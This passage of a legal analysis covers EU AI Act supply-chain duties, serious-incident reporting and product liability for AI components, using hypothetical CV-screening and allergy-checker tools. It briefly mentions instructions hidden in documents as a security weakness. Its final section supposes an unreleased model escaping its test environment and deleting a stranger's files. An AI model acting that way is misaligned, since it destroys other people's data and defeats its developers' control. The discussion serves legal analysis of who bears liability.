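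| Article 12: record-keeping | What the model received and returned, and which version replied | M or its cloud host; V | Log every request and reply on V's own servers |
| Article 13: instructions for use | Error rates; limits of the model; planned replacements | V; M | State only what V has measured, and warn R that the model may change |
| Article 14: human oversight | Whether the model's stated reasons are reliable; who will read the CVs | M and V; R | Show recruiters the relevant lines of the CV beside each score |
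| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Known weaknesses and attacks; how much answers vary | M; V | Attack the tool itself, and repeat each test several times |
| Article 72: monitoring after sale | Updates to the model; mistakes that recruiters notice | M; R | Rerun the sample CVs every week, and ask R for regular reports |

V can get most of the accuracy figures without M's help, because it can test the finished tool. Security is harder for V to handle alone. If M knows of forty ways to hide an instruction in a document and V thinks of only ten, V may protect its tool against those ten and believe the tool is safe.

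Article 10 is the hardest for V to meet, because V can't inspect M's training data. The article has a lighter rule for systems whose development involves no training of models, under which only the test data must meet the quality criteria. V could argue that this rule should apply because V trained nothing itself. An authority might answer that the tool depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. If the authority is right, V can't lawfully sell the tool without some information from M.

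M's refusal doesn't excuse V, which still signs the declaration of conformity. V can complain to a market surveillance authority, but a fine on M two years later would not give V the missing test results in time. Threatening to switch suppliers may be more effective, provided V is a large customer or another developer offers better documentation.

Article 25(4) covers only firms that supply something for the system, and R supplies nothing, so R's contribution is easy to overlook. V's contract with R should therefore require R to report rankings that its recruiters found wrong.

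### Trade secrets

M will often refuse on the ground that V is asking for a trade secret. Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. The reference to paragraph 3, on lifts and other products, looks like a drafting mistake for paragraph 4, on written agreements, because only paragraph 4 requires anyone to share information. This summer's amendments left the reference in place. This may matter little in practice, since a recital says that sharing information along the chain should not compromise trade secrets.

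Schnurr suggests choosing how to share information according to how sensitive it is. M could publish general facts, such as what each version of the model is for, and give V test results under a confidentiality agreement. For the most sensitive material, such as the sources of its training data, M could let an independent firm inspect the material and tell V only the conclusion. V might learn, for instance, that the training data included CVs from at least twenty EU countries, without seeing any of the CVs.

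An outside examiner would be most useful for Article 10, where V has no good substitute. But V would have to rely on a report whose evidence it couldn't check, and somebody would have to pay for it. M could reduce the cost by commissioning one examination for all its high-risk customers.

Schnurr also considers letting suppliers give sensitive information to an authority instead of to the provider. As he acknowledges, this would change who is owed the duty, and Article 25(4) provides no clear basis for it. It would also help V less, because even if M's data satisfied the authority, V would still not know which weaknesses to test for.

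The agreement should also specify which information M must volunteer and which V must request. M should announce changes and newly discovered weaknesses without waiting for a request, because V can't ask about an update it has never heard of. V has to ask about facts that matter only to V, such as how the model handles Flemish school certificates. A contract might require M to give V 60 days' notice before retiring a version, answer ordinary questions within ten working days, and answer within one day if the tool may be harming applicants.

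### Cloud hosts and other firms in between

V may have no contract with M. Many firms rent models from a cloud company that runs several developers' models on its own servers. If V rents M's model from such a company, C, M supplies C and C supplies V. C may know little about how M trained the model, and M may never have heard of V.

Schnurr compares two ways of passing on information. V could make an agreement with every supplier, however distant, which seems closest to the wording of Article 25(4). Or information could follow the existing contracts, so that V asks C and C asks M. He prefers the second way because V can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify.

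The number of agreements required supports his view. Suppose V buys an agent that combines four models, and each model's developer has three suppliers. V would need separate agreements with 17 firms under the first approach, but with only one under the second.

A chain fails if any one firm doesn't pass the information on. C must agree to help V, but M doesn't clearly owe C anything under Article 25(4), since C is not the provider of a high-risk system. C may have nothing to pass on unless it has bargained for the information in its contract with M. C may also escape a fine, because the new penalty applies to "providers and operators" and a company that only rents out servers is probably neither. An arrangement through C should therefore include a direct channel for urgent warnings, so that news of a dangerous fault doesn't wait in C's support queue.

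Logs are a particular problem with cloud hosts. Article 12 requires the tool to record events, but V often can't see what happens on C's servers. If a rejected applicant complains and V's records show only the final score, V may need C's logs to find out that a different version of the model was running that day.

Some suppliers are even harder to reach an agreement with. An agent may call a search engine or another web service whose operator doesn't know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. A written agreement is hardly possible in such a case. The open-source exception usually doesn't help either, because a service that costs nothing to use is not necessarily under an open-source licence. Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The search engine's operator would then have no duties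 under that provision, but V would remain responsible for whatever its tool found there. V can avoid this problem by letting the tool use only services with which V has a contract.

### Guidelines and model contracts are still missing

The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between high-risk providers and their suppliers. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In June, Schnurr described the guidelines as forthcoming. The European Parliament and Council kept Article 25 among the subjects the Commission must cover and set no date for it, though they set a date of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product law.

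Model terms would help V more than M, because M has lawyers who can write its standard contract, while V may have to accept whatever M offers. If the AI Office published a fair set of terms, V could at least point out where M's contract is less fair. But the terms would remain voluntary, and M could still refuse to negotiate.

The timetable makes this harder. Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so it doesn't apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. V should have finished its assessment by that day, so it needs M's answers months earlier, before Article 25 obliges M to give them. Until Article 25 applies, V can rely only on the documents M already owes it as the developer of a general-purpose model, and those need not include test results. If V signs a three-year contract with M this winter, it should write the missing duties into that contract.

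## Who reports and who pays when harm occurs

The CV tool may still harm somebody even if V and M sign a good agreement and complete every assessment. The AI Act determines who must then tell the authorities, and liability law governs compensation. V's declaration of conformity does not bind a court deciding liability.

Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a relevant safety requirement. Compliance doesn't protect a company to the same extent, because it is only one of the circumstances the court considers. The company can use the safety requirements as a defence only if following them is what made the product defective.

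### How news of an incident travels

Suppose a recruiter at R notices that in six months no applicant with a career break has reached an interview. If R concludes that this is a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to inform V immediately, and then any distributor and the market surveillance authority. If R can't reach V, R must file the provider's report itself.

V should not rely only on R's call. Article 72 requires V to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires V to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little effect on V before December 2027.

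EU AI Act's *Article 73*, as reprinted with the Act's definitions, covers incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the kinds of harm that count:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
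- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the draft, a system is malfunctioning if, for instance, it performs worse than its technical documentation states. If V's documentation gives an error rate of 6% and the true rate is 20%, the tool is malfunctioning, but V has to report this only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

The Commission judges causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the incident. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough, and a human decision between the incident and the harm does not break that link. In one of its examples, a recruitment system rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who pass. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. V therefore has some incentive to blame R's recruiters, though R's own notice to the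 authority makes this harder.

The Commission wants reports of fundamental rights infringements only when they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, a limit that the Act's definition does not contain. This narrower reading would spare authorities thousands of reports about single applicants. But R and V's other customers may each see only a dozen suspicious rejections, and only V can add up the cases across customers.

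V normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident. It has 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", such as the same unlawful practice harming people in three member states at once. It can send an incomplete report first. V must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could hide the cause.

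For medical devices, Article 73 reporting covers only infringements of fundamental rights. If S's stroke software injures a patient, S reports the injury under medical device law instead.

M may be the last to hear about a serious incident, because Article 73 does not require V to tell M, although V will probably do so if it needs M's help to find the cause. If M's model poses systemic risk, M must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it can report only those it knows about. National authorities must also report serious incidents to the Commission. If those reports name the model, the Commission might notice that three unrelated products with the same fault all run on M's model. V's contract with M should require both firms to warn each other, and require M to keep the version involved until the investigation ends. Otherwise M might replace that version in a routine update and destroy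 evidence that V has to preserve.

### Software is now a product

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive left it unclear whether software was a product. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), classes software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability does not depend on fault, so even a careful manufacturer has to pay if its product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and this caused the damage.

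The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive covered only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Older software stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it, which makes it a new product.

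Several firms can be liable for the same damage:

- the manufacturer of the finished product, including for defective components that it built in or approved
- the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service
- the importer and the authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU

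The directive takes its definition of substantial modification from product safety law. A firm that becomes a provider under the AI Act by substantially modifying a system will therefore generally become liable as a manufacturer too.

The directive does not mention general-purpose models, but M's model is almost certainly a component. The definition of a component covers intangible items and digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. M should therefore have the same liability whether it supplies a copy of its model or rents out access through an interface. Volunteers who publish free and open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their software into its product is liable for defects in that software.

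Under the directive, people but not companies can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough for a claim, so an applicant whom V's tool wrongly rejects cannot use the directive.

### What a victim can find out and must prove

A victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. A patient might therefore see test results that the hospital could not get from the vendor when it bought the product.

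The duty applies to the defendant's own evidence, so a patient who sues only S may not get access to M's records. This is a reason to sue both.

Courts must also presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| A defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage |
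| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the victim shows that what she alleges is likely |

The last row matters most for AI. According to a recital in the EU directive, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. Another treats a lack of legally required logs as a breach that leads to a presumption of defect. However, the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, victims will have to find a breach of another law, such as the Medical Device Regulation.

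Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. If M never ran an obvious test, its ignorance limits what it must disclose under Article 25 of the AI Act but is no defense against an injured patient's claim.

### Where the directive has become national law

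Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

The Bundestag then adopted the German law in October, and it applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. In Austria, the consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but there was still no government bill in early December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

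A private party normally cannot use a directive to sue another private party until national law adopts the directive's rules. A patient in a country that misses the deadline for adopting them may therefore have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ somewhat. The law firm Covington (2025), in an overview it updated this August, notes that Finland's draft does not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany and most other countries with drafts keep that defence. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from its existing information, but Finland's limits orders to evidence that already exists. This difference could matter a good deal to a patient whose evidence is scattered across millions of log entries.

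### One injury with three possible causes

Suppose S sells H an allergy checker built on M's model. The checker reads a patient's records and lists her allergies before a doctor prescribes anything. Because it can't read handwritten notes, the instructions require the doctor to ask about allergies whenever the patient can answer. The checker misses one patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor gives her amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the reaction causes lasting injuries worth €300,000 in compensation.

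| What went wrong | Who may be liable | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| M's model skips entries in the middle of long records, and the patient was too ill to answer questions | S and M | The checker was defective and this caused her injury; against M, also that the model was defective and made the checker so |
| S's software sends M's model only the last 30 pages of a record to save money, and the patient was too ill to answer | S | The checker was defective and this caused her injury |
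| The allergy was in a handwritten note, and H had told doctors to stop asking patients in order to save time | H, and possibly the doctor | Usually that H or the doctor was at fault and this caused her injury |

**The model was defective.** The patient's claim against S is fairly simple, because S is liable for M's model as well as for its own code. Her claim against M is harder. M will argue that a general-purpose model is not defective just because it sometimes overlooks a line, since M never promised that it would find every allergy. M will also cite any terms that exclude medical use. A contract can't limit M's liability to the patient, but a court considers how M presented the model when deciding how much safety the public could expect.

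The patient can reply that medical use was foreseeable and that a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Either side could win, because without a stated use it is unclear how good the model has to be. M's model is hard to certify for the same reason.

If S pays, national law determines how much it can recover from M. The ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so M's standard terms may cap what it owes S. With a cap of €20,000, S would bear the other €280,000 for a fault in a model it could not inspect. The directive also lets small software firms agree with their customers to waive reimbursement, but M is too large to qualify.

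**The vendor's adaptation caused the error.** M's model correctly read everything it received, so M can show that the defect came from the design of S's product. M could probably prove this using S's logs.

The answer changes if H's own IT department shortened the records to make the checker faster. If this is a substantial modification, H may be liable as the manufacturer of the modified checker, unless H proves that the defect is in a part the modification did not affect. If the modification is not substantial, the directive does not apply to H, and the patient has to show that H was at fault.

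**The hospital ignored the instructions.** The directive does not cover H because H only used the checker, so the patient relies on national law, which usually requires fault. S's instructions are good evidence of what a careful hospital would have done, though a court need not treat them as decisive. Causation is easy to prove if the patient knew about her allergy and could have told the doctor.

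S may still be liable alongside H. Suppose the checker displays "No allergies" in large green letters even when it has found handwritten notes it can't read. Busy doctors will predictably stop asking about allergies, and a court must consider foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective. If the checker is defective, H's mistake does not reduce what S owes the patient. A vendor therefore can't shift every risk to its customers by adding instructions to the manual.

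National law determines whether a patient can also sue the notified body that certified the checker, as it did for women with PIP implants.

### When nobody can separate the causes

The patient may not know which of these happened. M may have retired the model version, and the logs may contain only the finished list of allergies.

She does not have to separate M's mistakes from S's, because S is liable for a defect in either part. If both firms are liable, she can claim the full €300,000 from either one. S and M must then settle their shares between themselves.

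Suppose the experts put the chance that M's model skipped the entry at 45%, the chance that S's software cut it off at 35%, and the chance that the list was complete but the doctor misread it at 20%. Courts rarely reason in exact percentages, but the numbers show why S is the best defendant:

| Defendant | Chance that it is responsible |
|---|---|
| S, for its own code and M's model | 80% |
| M, for the model | 45% |
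| H, for the doctor's mistake | 20% |

The patient is in a worse position if the doubt is between the product and the hospital. If a defect and a doctor's mistake are equally probable, she could lose against both S and H, even though one of them certainly caused her injury. When proof is excessively difficult, the directive lowers the standard of proof against S by requiring only that a defect be "likely". But it sets no figure for "likely", and it doesn't ease her claim against H. National rules on uncertain causes differ, so the result may depend on where she was treated.

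H can reduce this uncertainty by recording what the checker displayed and what the doctor did next. Those records may show that H was at fault, but H may also need them to show that it was not.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

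The proposal would probably not have helped the patient much against H, because one of its recitals excluded cases where AI only advised the person who made the decision. It might have done more for people whom a system rejects before any human looks at them.

An applicant whom V's tool wrongly rejects currently has to rely mainly on anti-discrimination and data protection law. EU rules on sex discrimination already help her by requiring the employer to disprove discrimination once she has shown facts that suggest it. But while an injured patient can claim directly against the vendor, she normally has to claim against R, the firm that knows least about the software. R can then recover its loss from V only if their contract or national law allows it.

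The debate has reopened this autumn. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups supporting the Commission's president disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

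AI agents can also cause harm during testing. If an unreleased model escaped from M's test environment and deleted a stranger's files, M could argue that it had not yet placed any product on the market or put one into service, which is a complete defence under the Product Liability Directive. The stranger would then have to prove that M was careless, using evidence that only M has.

A new law could be narrower than the one the Commission withdrew. It could make developers liable without fault for damage their tests cause outside the test environment, and let people who sue a deployer obtain its logs on the same terms as people who sue a manufacturer can obtain evidence. Some countries' procedural law already allows part of this, but a victim's chances should not depend on which country she lives in.
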